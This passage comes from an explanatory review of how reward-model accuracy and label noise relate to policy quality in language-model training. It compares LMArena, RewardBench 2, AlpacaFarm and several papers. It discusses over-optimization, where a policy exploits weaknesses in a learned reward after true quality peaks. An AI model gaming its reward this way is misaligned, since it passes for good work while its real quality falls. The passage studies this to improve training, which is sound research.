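The two columns have a correlation of 0.71, so accuracy helps predict the outcome, but not precisely. Two reward models with about 62 percent accuracy produced policies 28 points apart, and four of the nine reward models brought no gain. Accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor that LMArena found. Measures of whether a reward model ranks whole chatbots in the right order had almost no relation to the outcome.

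A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the policy's score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.80. LMArena suggests that training can exploit a weakness in any area. This fits the argument about rare errors. But the correlation comes from only nine reward models, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the researchers found it after trying many ways of combining the categories.

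Both columns also depend on votes from the same site, so a bias that voters share raises both. A rule that always prefers the longer response matched 59.8 percent of the votes on hard prompts, a higher share than three of the nine reward models matched. When the researchers adjusted the policies' scores for style, accuracy on human votes predicted those scores slightly less well, while accuracy on questions with known answers predicted them as well as before.

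*RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that a reward model's score on the benchmark strongly predicts results from best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of language models. The paper cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that the spread of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses affects training. Random label flips shrink the gaps between scores, so they could slow a policy's progress even when they leave the ranking intact.

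### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from when researchers measured quality. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the peak and recorded quality there. Coste and colleagues compared final results after a fixed amount of optimization, by which time a policy trained on a noisy reward model may be well past its peak quality. Random label errors may do little harm if the developer stops training at the peak, but further training can erase much or all of the gain. Finding the peak takes new human judgements of the policy's responses, since the learned reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

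The amount of data also affects when the peak comes. If K should grow with log(pM), the best N in best-of-N sampling should grow roughly in proportion to M. Uniform flips at 25 percent make labels about a quarter as informative, so the peak would come at about a quarter of the N. That could be why over-optimization appeared within AlpacaFarm's range of 1,024 samples at 25 percent flips but not at 17.5 percent. AlpacaFarm had only 10,000 comparisons. Coste and colleagues made five passes over theirs, which gave their models more chance to memorize flipped labels than a single pass would.

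Uniform flips may also be worse for a policy that searches hard for high-scoring responses. They shrink large reward gaps the most, which makes it harder for best-of-N sampling to distinguish excellent responses from good ones. Gao and colleagues saw no such disadvantage, possibly because they used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs and does not search for the highest-scoring response. This may also be why a stronger divergence penalty did not help their policies, although it prevented over-optimization in Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments.

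These language-model experiments added only errors without a consistent direction, so they provide little evidence about policies trained on biased labels. The difference matters in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), where human labels contradicted the programmed reward on 55 and 60 percent of pairs in two simulated robot-hand tasks. The paper treats this as noise and supports its explanation by flipping labels at random in another simulation, where every method did worse as the flip rate approached 50 percent. But random flips at rates up to 50 percent can't reproduce labels that contradict the programmed reward 60 percent of the time. The labelers were probably judging the movements by something other than that reward.
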